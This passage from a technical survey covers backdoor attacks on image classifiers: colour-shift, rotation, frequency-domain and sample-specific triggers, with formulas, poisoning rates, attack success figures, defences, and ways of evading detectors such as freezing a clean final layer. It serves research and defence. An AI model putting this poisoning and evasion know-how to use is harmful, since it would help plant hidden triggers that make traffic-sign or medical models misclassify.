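If the three numbers stand for red, green and blue, the shift just adds a uniform pattern to the image and barely counts as a transformation. The main experiments use the LUV space, in which one number describes lightness and two describe colour. The conversion from LUV to red, green and blue is not linear, so a single LUV shift changes those values by different amounts in different pixels. Jiang and colleagues rely on people's tendency to recognise objects by shape more than by colour, so that a slightly tinted picture of a bird still looks ordinary.

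A small shift is hard to learn and a large one looks unnatural. To find a compromise, the attacker uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate shifts moves through the space of possible shifts. The attacker judges each candidate by briefly training a surrogate network on images that carry it. A low loss on those images means that the network picks the shift up easily. A penalty applies if the images' average PSNR or SSIM is too low or their LPIPS too high. Each candidate *t_i* then moves by a step *v_i*:

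$$v_i \leftarrow \omega v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - t_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - t_i)$$

Here *b_i* is the best shift this candidate has found so far, and *g* is the best any candidate has found. The step combines the candidate's previous direction with pulls towards *b_i* and *g*, weighted by the random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the constants ω, *c*₁ and *c*₂.

With 5% of the training images shifted and falsely labelled, the search improved clearly on a random shift:

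| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of backdoored model | ASR, random shift | ASR, searched shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 83.5% | 96.3% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 93.4% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | 71.7% | 69.1% | 87.1% | 98.2% |

The choice of search method matters less. A plain grid search over the three numbers did slightly better on three of the four datasets but took about three times as long.

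Because Color Backdoor's colour shift affects the whole image, it withstands treatments that remove fine detail. After JPEG compression of the CIFAR-10 test images, its attack success rate was still 96.9%, while WaNet's fell from 96.1% to 13.1%. After the images were shrunk and padded, the rates were 93.6% for Color Backdoor and 57.1% for WaNet.

The obvious countermeasure is to disturb the colours. Jiang and colleagues tried a random colour shift on each incoming image, but this worked only when the shift happened to run opposite to the trigger, and it sometimes raised ASR. Varying hue and saturation by up to 30% during training lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 to 91.1%. In a later journal version, Jiang, Li and colleagues consider two more defences, reducing the colour depth and turning the image grey before recolouring it.

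An attacker may also be able to produce a colour change with a camera. *Kaleidoscope* (2023) uses a red-green-blue filter as the trigger and reports an attack success rate above 84% in physical tests with varied lighting and shooting angles.

### Rotation

Nguyen and Tran ruled out rotation for WaNet, arguing that cameras often tilt, so a clean photograph could be identical to a triggered one. Two groups of researchers nevertheless made rotation work as a trigger in 2022. Rotating a 32×32 image by 16 degrees moves a pixel 15 pixels from the centre by about 4 pixels, far more than WaNet's warp does, but a tilted sign contains nothing that looks out of place.

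*Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses rotation as a trigger, relying on the fact that some angles are rare in training data. Nearly all stop signs stand upright, so a network learns little about a stop sign turned by 45 degrees, and a few rotated examples with false labels can determine how it classifies such signs. The attacker needs access only to the data. Wu and colleagues tested angles of 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees and poisoning rates from 0.01% to 5%.

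Rotating a digital image normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which a network could learn like any other patch. Wu and colleagues avoided the triangles by rotating a larger section of the original photograph and then cropping it, so real background filled the corners.

Xu and colleagues used a counterclockwise turn of 16 degrees as one trigger and a shift of 6 pixels to the right as another. They gave 5% of the training images the trigger and a false label. To teach the network to respond only to the 16-degree turn, they rotated all the other images by random angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction and kept the correct labels. Rotating the other images resembles WaNet's noise mode, but here an attacker who controls only the data does it before training. Xu and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 5%, which is the share of images with the trigger, although the attacker alters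 practically the whole dataset.

The rotation trigger reached an ASR of 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on GTSRB, and the shift trigger did about as well. On CIFAR-10, rotation lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 90.4%. Angles close to 16 degrees also activated the backdoor fairly often, which partly supports Nguyen and Tran's objection that a sign that happens to lean about that much gets the wrong label without any attacker present.

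Wu and colleagues also activated a backdoor by turning a physical stop sign. Xu and colleagues photographed real traffic signs with a phone at several angles, and their model gave the target label at the trained angle and the correct label at the others. They don't report how many photographs they took. Still, a sign photographed at an angle has no black corners, so the network must have learned something about the rotation itself.

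Wu and colleagues found that training on randomly rotated images protects a model if the trigger angle lies within the range of the random rotations. If the angle lies outside that range, the same training can strengthen the backdoor, probably because it teaches the network that other angles are harmless. Xu and colleagues' attacker does this on purpose. Training on every angle would close the gap, but Wu and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

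### Why patch defences fail, and what a later detector finds

None of these transformations uses the fixed mask and pattern that Neural Cleanse searches for, and the search returned meaningless shapes for Xu and colleagues' rotation. But Neural Cleanse still detected both WaNet and BppAttack when the attacker trained the network in the ordinary way. A network trained on a warp or a rounding rule can learn a pixel-level shortcut, which the search can find. Color Backdoor evaded detection without special training, perhaps because a uniform tint gives the search no small set of pixels to find.

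STRIP's blending disrupts most of these triggers. It mixes warped edges with straight ones, produces colour values that lie between BppAttack's 32 levels, and dilutes a colour shift, so the predictions vary as they do for a clean image. Wu and colleagues found that STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two methods that search the training set for poisoned images all failed to protect consistently against rotation triggers.

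A warp, tint or rotation changes the whole image, so there is no small trigger region for Grad-CAM to highlight. Its heatmap usually falls on the object, as it would for a model without a backdoor.

Repairing the model is difficult too. Neural attention distillation retrains a suspect network to match the internal attention maps of a copy the defender has fine-tuned on clean images. In Xu and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, it cut the ASR of a BadNets patch to 0.2% but left the ASR of a rotation trigger at 99.99%. When Wang and colleagues used it against BppAttack on the same dataset, ASR fell to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 14.2%, which made the model useless.

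More recent work looks for the backdoor's effect on the model rather than the trigger's appearance. Yu and colleagues' 2026 detector examines only the weights and biases of the final layer, where the network computes a score for each class. Whatever the trigger looks like, a triggered image has to give the target class the highest score, and training usually achieves this by changing that class's weights or bias in an unusual way. The same attack can change them differently in different models. BppAttack left the target class with the largest weights and bias in one EfficientNet model, but only stretched the lower end of the distribution of weights in a ResNet variant.

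Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 210 clean models and 1,200 backdoored ones, made with ten attacks including WaNet and BppAttack. It caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse caught 45.3% and wrongly flagged 13.8%. These are averages over all the attacks, and the benchmark contained neither colour shifts nor rotations. The researchers had also tuned the detector on models backdoored with the same ten attacks. When they tuned it on a random half of the attacks, it still caught 88.2% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on GTSRB.

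An attacker who controls training can get around this detector by taking the final layer from a clean model and freezing it while the rest of the network learns the backdoor. Detection then fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, but the method also lowered ASR by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by more than 2 points.

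## Triggers in the frequency domain

An image can be described as a grid of pixel values or, in the frequency domain, as a sum of waves. Some triggers that are hard to see in the pixels stand out in the frequency domain, so defenders have built detectors that analyze images there. Attackers have responded by designing triggers directly as changes to the waves.

### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression relies on, calculates how much of each wave in a fixed set an image contains. For a single row of 32 pixels, the DCT uses 32 waves, numbered 0 to 31, and wave *k* completes *k*/2 cycles across the row. Wave 0 is flat, wave 1 goes from light to dark once, and wave 31 alternates between light and dark at almost every pixel. The amount of each wave is its coefficient. Multiplying each wave by its coefficient and adding up the results gives back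 the original row.

In an *N*×*N* image, each wave has a vertical index *k*₁ and a horizontal index *k*₂:

$$X(k_1,k_2) = w(k_1)\,w(k_2)\sum_{n_1=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_2=0}^{N-1} x(n_1,n_2)\,\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi k_1}{N}\left(n_1+\tfrac12\right)\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi k_2}{N}\left(n_2+\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

Here *x*(*n*₁, *n*₂) is the pixel value in row *n*₁ and column *n*₂, *X* is the coefficient, and the two *w*s only set the scale. A 32×32 image has 1,024 coefficients per colour channel, as many as it has pixels.

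Coefficients with low indexes record gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, while those with high indexes record fine texture and sharp edges. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the low-index coefficients are by far the largest.

The SIG attack's wave of six cycles across 32 pixels falls near index 12, because DCT wave 12 also completes six cycles. SIG uses a sine and the DCT uses cosines, so the two don't line up exactly and some of the energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) goes to neighbouring indexes. Indexes 11, 12 and 13 together hold about 87% of it. A 3×3 white square in the corner of a black image spreads its energy over many coefficients, because many waves have to add up to a bright spot there and cancel everywhere else. No single coefficient holds more than about 3% of the energy, and some of it is at high indexes, where photographs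 have little.

### Traces among the high frequencies

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) compared the average DCT of clean images with that of images carrying eight existing triggers. The triggers included a BadNets square, the Hello Kitty blend, the square and the watermark from Trojaning Attack, and two faint optimised perturbations. All eight added energy at high frequencies.

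A patch has sharp edges, and the faint perturbations consist of fine detail. Zeng and colleagues attribute the blended trigger's traces to the mixing of two unrelated pictures, but this explanation seems incomplete. The DCT is linear, so the coefficients of a blend are a weighted average of the two pictures' coefficients, and blending can't create fine detail that neither picture had. The cartoon's hard outlines are a more likely source of the traces.

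The researchers trained a small neural network as a detector to distinguish the DCTs of clean images from those of altered ones. They made the altered images by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another image, and used none of the eight triggers in training. The detector caught an average of 98.5% of images with real triggers. A detector trained on pixels instead of DCT coefficients caught only 1.4% of the BadNets patches on CIFAR-10.

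The false alarms are less impressive. The paper reports overall accuracy on test sets that were half clean and half triggered, from which the last column of this table follows:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Triggered images caught, by trigger | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2% |
| German signs | German signs | 92.6–100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 96.2–99.99% | 63% |
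| CIFAR-10, then 200 images from German signs | German signs | 45.7–100% | 17% |
| German signs | Chinese signs | 86.8–100% | 71% |
| German signs, then 200 images from Chinese signs | Chinese signs | 87.1–100% | 33% |

The detector worked well on new triggers but poorly on new kinds of images, because it flagged most unfamiliar clean images as altered. Fine-tuning on 100 clean images and 100 altered copies reduced the false alarms, but users would be unlikely to accept a filter that still rejects a sixth or a third of clean images. On German traffic signs, fine-tuning also cut the detection rate for the blended cartoon trigger to 45.7%.

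### A trigger without fine detail

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger to evade their own detector. The obvious method is to take an ordinary patch or photograph and apply a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes and removes fine detail. This worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where ASR averaged 75.5% and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%.

The better method starts with a blank pattern and a classifier trained on clean data. For each image that the classifier doesn't yet assign to the target label, the program calculates the small change that would push the image towards that label. It passes this change through the low-pass filter, adds what remains to the pattern, and repeats the process until the pattern alone makes the classifier assign a chosen share of the images to the target label. The result is a universal adversarial perturbation made only of smooth shapes, and poisoning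 then strengthens its effect.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, the smooth trigger reached a 97.3% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. On German traffic signs, it reached 97.9%, and the original detector caught only 55.3% of the images containing the trigger.

The defender can also fine-tune the detector on images with the smooth trigger. On German signs, the fine-tuned detector caught 85.5% of these images, which left the attacker with an ASR of 13.3%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89.4% of images with other smoothed triggers that it had not seen. Fine-tuning on simple blurred patterns did not generalise to unseen smoothed triggers. A defender therefore needs a strong smooth trigger to train on, but can make one with the same procedure as the attacker.

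### FTrojan: adding to chosen coefficients

Zeng and colleagues optimised a pattern and used the frequency domain to restrict it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, specify the trigger itself as a change to two coefficients. Their attack, FTrojan, has four steps:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to YUV, a format in which Y stands for brightness and U and V for colour. People are less sensitive to small changes in U and V.
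2. Divide the U and V channels into blocks of 32×32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block.
3. Add a fixed number to the coefficients (15, 15) and (31, 31), normally 30 for small images and 50 for large ones.
4. Reverse the DCT and the colour conversion.

With the usual DCT scaling, adding 30 to both coefficients changes each U or V value by less than 4 levels out of 255. The coefficient (31, 31) represents the finest wave in the block and holds about two thirds of the Checkerboard trigger's energy.

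All four steps are linear, so apart from rounding and clipping, FTrojan adds the same fixed pattern to every 32×32 block. The pattern closely resembles SIG's, but its waves are finer and fainter and are placed in the colour channels.

The attacker needs access only to the data. With 5% of the training images poisoned and falsely labelled, the attack success rate was between 99.3% and 99.97% on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 40.9 decibels, compared with 25.2 for SIG.

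The choice of coefficient made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, a trigger at (28, 28) reached 99.9%, while one at (8, 8) reached 13.7%. Photographs vary a lot in their low-frequency content, so a fixed change there is probably hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between pictures. But the results for low indexes were erratic, with 70.9% at (4, 4) and 84.2% at (2, 6).

Skipping the colour conversion and adding the same numbers directly to the red, green and blue channels gave a higher PSNR on CIFAR-10 (45.7 decibels), meaning a fainter trigger by that measure, but a lower ASR (96.0%). PSNR doesn't account for the eye's weaker sensitivity to colour than to brightness, so it can't show whether people would notice the converted version less.

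Wang and colleagues also tested the attack with correct labels. They first used adversarial perturbations to make the poisoned images harder to recognise, much as Turner and colleagues did, and raised the added number to 50. ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.9%.

### FIBA: mixing amplitudes and keeping phase

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used the Fourier transform, a relative of the DCT that describes each wave by its amplitude (its strength) and its phase (the position of its crests). Phase largely determines where edges and shapes lie, so moderate changes to the amplitudes leave the picture's content recognisable.

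The attacker picks a trigger image *r* and mixes its amplitudes into those of the image *x*:

$$A' = \big[(1-\alpha)\,A_x + \alpha\,A_r\big]\,M + A_x\,(1-M)$$

The mask *M* is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 for the rest, and α is usually 0.15. If a low-frequency wave has an amplitude of 200 in *x* and 100 in *r*, the new amplitude is 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 100 = 185. The program then rebuilds the image from *A′* and the original phases. The resulting pixel changes depend on the image, unlike FTrojan's fixed pattern.

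Feng and colleagues designed FIBA for medical images. On 25,331 skin photographs in eight diagnostic classes, with 10% poisoned, it reached an ASR of 99.5%. Clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% without an attack. BadNets, a blended image and WaNet also had ASRs above 99%. FIBA had a clearer advantage over WaNet on kidney scans, where it made a model mark tumour pixels as healthy organ with 71.4% success, against 21.7% for WaNet. That task needs a label for every pixel, and WaNet's warp moves pixels away from their labels.

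A network trained only on clean and poisoned images also responded to the wrong trigger images 83.1% of the time. The researchers therefore added training images mixed with other photographs and kept their correct labels, as in WaNet's noise mode. This reduced the rate to 7.2%.

FIBA's results on ordinary photographs depend heavily on how strongly it alters the image. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) reports 95.1% ASR for a conspicuous version (19.4 decibels PSNR). *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 68.8% for a fainter one (29.7 decibels). The two tests also used different networks.

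### Choosing frequencies by the model's sensitivity

Hammoud and Ghanem argue that earlier attacks chose their frequencies arbitrarily. Their attacker controls the training and first trains a clean network, then adds a faint wave of a single frequency to a batch of clean images and records the network's error rate. Repeating this for every frequency produces a map of the network's sensitivity.

The attacker then selects the most sensitive frequencies, about 10% of the total for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, and replaces their values with fixed numbers:

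$$T(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x)\,(1-M) + A\big)$$

*F* is the Fourier transform, *M* marks the chosen frequencies, and *A* holds the new values. This attack overwrites the image's original values at those frequencies, as a patch overwrites pixels, whereas FTrojan adds a number to them. The size of the change therefore depends on the original values.

On ImageNet with 1% of the training images poisoned, triggers in the most sensitive frequencies gave an ASR of 87.7%. Two random selections of frequencies gave 53.9% and 56.9%, and two selections of the least sensitive frequencies gave 22.6% and 0.3%. Hammoud and Ghanem explain that the network already relies on the sensitive frequencies for ordinary classification, so it can easily learn a trigger there. Other factors also matter. When they doubled the poisoning rate, the ASR of the weakest selection rose from 0.3% to 92.8%, helped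 by much larger changes to the image (a PSNR of 31.2 dB, against about 47 dB for the sensitive frequencies).

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) for a ResNet-18 was 1.5% with 0.1% of the images poisoned, 72.3% with 0.2% and 99.4% with 1%. For a VGG-19, the rate was only 1.6% with 0.4% of the images poisoned. The researchers suggest that VGG-19 loses the faint signal across its layers because it lacks skip connections, which carry the output of early layers directly to later ones.

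*WPDA* (2024) instead analyses the dataset to find the frequency regions that networks rely on. It uses wavelet packets, which split an image into frequency bands and preserve the location of each detail.

### Filtering, and what it costs

A defender who can't recognise a high-frequency trigger may still be able to erase it by removing fine detail from every incoming image. Hammoud and Ghanem tried JPEG compression and an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short code and then reconstructs it. On CIFAR-10, both defences disabled Hammoud and Ghanem's own attack and FTrojan. FIBA, which alters low frequencies, kept an ASR of 92.9% after compression and 71.4% after the autoencoder, while the clean accuracy of the FIBA model fell from 92.5% to 83.8% and 82.3% respectively.

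Attackers can counter this by training on compressed or reconstructed copies of the poisoned images, so that the network also learns what the trigger looks like when processed this way. Hammoud and Ghanem found that ASR then stayed above 80% even under compression strong enough to lower clean accuracy by 10 points. When poisoned images are scarce, however, training on compressed copies can weaken the attack on uncompressed images, reducing ASR from 72.3% to 18.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

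A data-only attacker can choose a trigger that survives filtering. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) run images through common filters and pick the frequencies that change least. Of these, they keep those whose values differ most between images, so that setting them all to one value alters each image differently. They keep the correct labels and report an ASR above 90%. But the PSNR on CIFAR-10 is 24.1 decibels, about as low as SIG's, so to make the trigger survive filtering, they gave up much of the faintness that had made the frequency domain attractive.

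### Searching the low frequencies

Qiao and colleagues looked for a trigger that is faint, survives filtering and leaves no conspicuous trace in the spectrum. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) had already criticised FTrojan and FIBA for being visible in the frequency domain. In Qiao and colleagues' plots of average spectra, FTrojan appears as two spikes and FIBA as a general shift.

Their attack, LFBA, changes three DCT coefficients in the lowest 18% of the spectrum. The attacker has no access to the victim's network or training, and therefore uses a partly trained substitute to judge candidate triggers. The search minimises

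$$\sum_{x} L\big(f_{\text{sub}}(T(x)),\, t\big) \;+\; \big\| \text{DCT}\big(T(x) - x\big) \big\|_2$$

The first term is small when the substitute *f*_sub learns the trigger easily. The second is the overall size of the change to the spectrum. A correctly scaled DCT preserves the sum of squares, so this penalty limits the change to the pixels by the same amount. The attacker also caps the change to each coefficient. These limits keep the change small in both domains, but the formula doesn't require the new spectrum to look natural.

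The search proposes three coefficients and the amounts to add, trains the substitute briefly on images with that trigger, and keeps the proposal if it improves on the best score so far. Qiao and colleagues call this simulated annealing, a form of evolutionary search, but it is closer to random search because, as they describe it, it accepts only improvements and draws each proposal afresh. Standard annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Random search can still help, given how much ASR varied between neighbouring low frequencies in FTrojan's tests.

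With 5% of the images poisoned, LFBA's ASR was at least 99.7% on five datasets, and its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 44.3 decibels. The researchers then filtered the CIFAR-10 test images. "Full spectrum" is the same search without the restriction to low frequencies, and the accuracy column gives the range over the four backdoored models:

| Filter | Clean accuracy | ASR, BadNets patch | ASR, FTrojan | ASR, LFBA | ASR, full spectrum |
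|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2–92.9% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 66.2–72.2% | 15.1% | 6.5% | 98.5% | 7.8% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 39.8–53.5% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| Wiener filter, 3×3 | 69.1–71.9% | 96.0% | 10.5% | 98.2% | 6.9% |
| BM3D denoising, mild | 87.1–88.3% | 98.4% | 15.8% | 99.1% | 13.6% |

The Wiener filter adjusts its smoothing to the local variation in the picture, and BM3D removes noise by comparing similar blocks. BM3D is the only filter here with a tolerable loss of clean accuracy. It lowered the FTrojan model's clean accuracy by about five points and cut ASR to 15.8%, but had almost no effect on LFBA. Blurring made the classifier nearly useless before it weakened LFBA, because the low frequencies that carry the trigger also carry the shapes of the objects. The accuracy loss would probably be smaller for a classifier trained on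 filtered images.

Wang and colleagues reported that FTrojan could bypass defences based on smoothing or "significantly degenerate" their performance. Only the second half of that claim fits the results in the table, where blurring erases the trigger but lowers clean accuracy by about 25 points.

The evidence that LFBA escapes detection is weaker than the evidence that it survives filtering. Qiao and colleagues show that the average spectrum of 10,000 triggered images looks like that of clean ones, but they report no detection rate for Zeng and colleagues' detector. A trained detector can use combinations of coefficients that a person looking at an average would miss, and Zeng and colleagues' detector had already learned to recognise smooth triggers after retraining.

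Attackers still use high frequencies. The Checkerboard attack of 2026 uses the highest frequency an image can hold, and about half of its test images got past the FREAK detector.

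## Triggers that differ from image to image

FTrojan, LFBA and Checkerboard add practically the same pattern to every picture, so a defender who recovers that pattern once has found the whole trigger. Other attackers vary the trigger to prevent this. Papers call such triggers "dynamic", "input-aware" or "sample-specific", often as if the words meant the same thing, but there are three different ways to make a trigger vary:

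- The attacker draws each trigger at random from a set, whatever the image shows.
- A finished program computes the trigger from the image.
- The attacker trains a trigger generator, itself a neural network, together with the classifier.

The last way, using a generator, can overlap with the other two, because the generator may take the image or only random numbers as input. A trigger is sample-specific only if it depends on the image that carries it.

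### Random patches in random places

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes three attacks that use small square patches. The simplest, Random Backdoor, fills each patch with new random values and pastes it at one of four positions. With a single target label, ASR was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and did not fall on the other two datasets.

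The network probably recognises the noise itself, which stands out from a photograph whatever the colours are. It can't have memorised a pattern, because the same patch almost never appears twice.

In another version, every label is a target, and each has its own region of the image. The program draws the patches for all labels from the same distribution, so the network can't use the colours to identify the label and has to rely on the position. ASR was still about 100% for every label.

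The second attack, BaN, replaces the random colours with a generator *g* that turns random numbers *z* into a patch. The attacker trains it with the classifier *f*, using two losses:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \sum L\big(f(x),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{backdoor}} = \sum L\big(f(T(x, g(z))),\, t\big)$$

Each training step updates the classifier to lower the sum of the clean and backdoor losses, and the generator to lower only the backdoor loss. The third attack, c-BaN, also gives the generator the target label. Each label then has its own patterns, so the triggers for all labels can share the same positions. With a backdoor for every label of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was between 92.0% and 92.1% for the three attacks, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

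Neither loss rewards variety, and on MNIST, BaN produced nearly identical patches until Salem and colleagues made the generator more random by adding a dropout layer at its output.

### ISSBA: the same message in different pixels

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, compute the trigger from the image. Their attack, ISSBA, borrows from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target label, and returns a slightly altered image. A decoder network has to read the string back from the altered image. The attacker trains both together on clean images to minimise

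$$2.0\,L_{\text{pixel}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{LPIPS}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{critic}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{string}}$$

The first three terms penalise visible changes. *L*_pixel measures the size of the pixel changes, *L*_LPIPS measures the perceptual distance, and *L*_critic comes from another network that evaluates the altered images. *L*_string grows when the decoder misreads the string.

The attacker then uses the encoder to hide the same string in some training images and gives them the target label. The victim trains an ordinary classifier on the data and never sees the encoder or the decoder, so the attacker needs to control only the data. The classifier learns to connect the target label with the residual, the difference between an altered image and its original.

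With 10% of the training images poisoned, a ResNet-18 gave these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of backdoored model | ASR | PSNR | Largest pixel change (levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 85.8% | 85.5% | 99.5% | 27.2 dB | 83 |
| MS-Celeb-1M, 100 people | 97.3% | 96.5% | 100% | 28.7 dB | 91 |

The attack success rate was still above 95% at a poisoning rate of 2%. The changes to the images are not small, although Li and colleagues call the trigger invisible in their title and judge that the pictures look natural. On CIFAR-10, LFBA's PSNR was about 16 decibels higher than their attack's, which means LFBA altered the images less.

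Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if no two images carry the same trigger. This is a weak requirement, since two residuals that differ in a single pixel would meet it. In a more informative test, they added the residual computed for one image to a different image. This activated the backdoor 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on faces. Almost any face's residual therefore worked on almost any other face, which the researchers suggest may be because most faces have similar features.

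The string and the encoder that hides it stay the same across images. A single decoder can read the string from every altered image, so the images must have something in common, though not a fixed set of pixel changes. Two further results suggest that the classifier learns to detect this common mark and largely ignores the picture. An encoder trained on faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet, and when the researchers hid the string in images of pure random noise, the ImageNet classifier gave all of them the target label.

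### Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor: a trigger that must fail elsewhere

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), published a year before WaNet, trains the classifier so that a trigger made for one image fails on others. The attacker controls the training and uses a generator *g* that produces a pattern for each image. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, produces the mask, and the usual patch formula combines mask, pattern and image.

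For each training image *x*, the program picks another image *x′* at random and chooses one of three modes:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \begin{cases} L\big(f(T(x, g(x))),\, t\big) & \text{with probability } 0.1 \\ L\big(f(T(x, g(x'))),\, y\big) & \text{with probability } 0.1 \\ L\big(f(x),\, y\big) & \text{with probability } 0.8 \end{cases}$$

In the top line, an image with its own trigger gets the target label. In the middle line, the cross-trigger mode, an image with another image's trigger keeps its correct label. The network therefore has to detect whether the trigger matches the image. WaNet's noise mode later applied the same idea to warps.

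A second loss keeps the generator from giving every image the same pattern:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}$$

If two images are 10 units apart and their triggers are 5 units apart, this diversity loss is 2. If the triggers are 0.1 units apart, the loss is 100. The attacker minimises the sum of the two losses.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on images with another image's trigger |
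|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

The last column shows that the rule holds most of the time. On CIFAR-10, another image's trigger still lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger rose from about 80% with the lowest share of training images in cross-trigger mode to 93% with the highest.

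Nguyen and Tran also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the cross-trigger mode, clean accuracy and ASR stayed the same, but accuracy on images with another image's trigger fell to about 10%, meaning that any trigger worked on any image. Neural Cleanse then easily detected the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43. The diversity loss was still in place, so making triggers look different from image to image is not enough to protect a backdoor from Neural Cleanse.

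Without the diversity loss, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The attack mode and the cross-trigger mode then assigned different labels to identical images, so the classifier learned nothing and had 10% accuracy in every test. Removing both the diversity loss and the cross-trigger mode turned the attack into an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

### LIRA: searching for a faint trigger during training

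Nguyen and Tran concede that their patterns look unnatural. LIRA, which Khoa Doan and three colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a faint pattern to the whole image instead and limits how far any pixel value may move:

$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x), \qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here ξ stands for the generator's weights. The best generator depends on the classifier, and the classifier has to learn whatever the generator produces, so the training problem has two levels. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) uses an objective of this type to attack programs that locate objects. For a single target label it reads

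$$\min_\theta \sum \alpha\, L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta\, L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*}(x)),\, t\big), \qquad \xi^* = \arg\min_\xi \sum L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x)),\, t\big)$$

The problem on the right is to find the generator that best pushes images towards the target label, given the current classifier. The problem on the left is to find a classifier that labels clean images correctly and assigns the target label to images altered by that generator. The attacker updates both the generator and the classifier in every training step. Once the generator has stopped changing much, the attacker freezes it and trains only the classifier.

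The generator's task resembles making adversarial examples, except that the classifier also learns to respond to the trigger. This helps explain why such a faint trigger can succeed so often. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested LIRA on vision transformers for comparison with their PASTA attack. LIRA's ASR was 100% on all four datasets, with clean accuracy between 74.4% and 98.3%.

This objective has no cross-trigger term, so although the generator can adapt its pattern to each image, it can also use nearly the same pattern on all of them.

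### Marksman: any target label on demand

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, extended the method so that the attacker can choose the label at test time. IU also allows this, but gives each class one fixed trigger. Marksman's generator receives both the image and the desired class *c*, and computes a pattern *g(c, x)* that changes no pixel value by more than about 13 levels out of 255. The generator minimises

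$$\sum_{c \neq y} L\big(f(x + g(c,x)),\, c\big) - \beta\,\|g(c,x)\|_2$$

The second term rewards larger patterns within the pixel limit, so that the trigger spreads over the whole image instead of shrinking to a few pixels. The classifier minimises its loss on clean images plus about 0.8 times its loss on triggered ones. Changing the generator constantly would slow the classifier's training, so the attacker switches to a new version only about once per pass through the data.

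For comparison, Doan and colleagues gave each class its own patch or its own WaNet warp. With 10% of the images poisoned, the results averaged over all target classes were as follows:

| Dataset | Marksman, clean accuracy | Marksman, ASR | One patch per class, ASR | One warp per class, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 100% | 29.8% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 100% | 48.7% | 30.8% |
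| GTSRB | 97.9% | 99.7% | 37.6% | 1.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.5% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 37.6% |

Marksman lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. The patches also worked well when the attacker poisoned half of the images, with an ASR of at least 95.1%, but clean accuracy then fell by 2 to 6 points.

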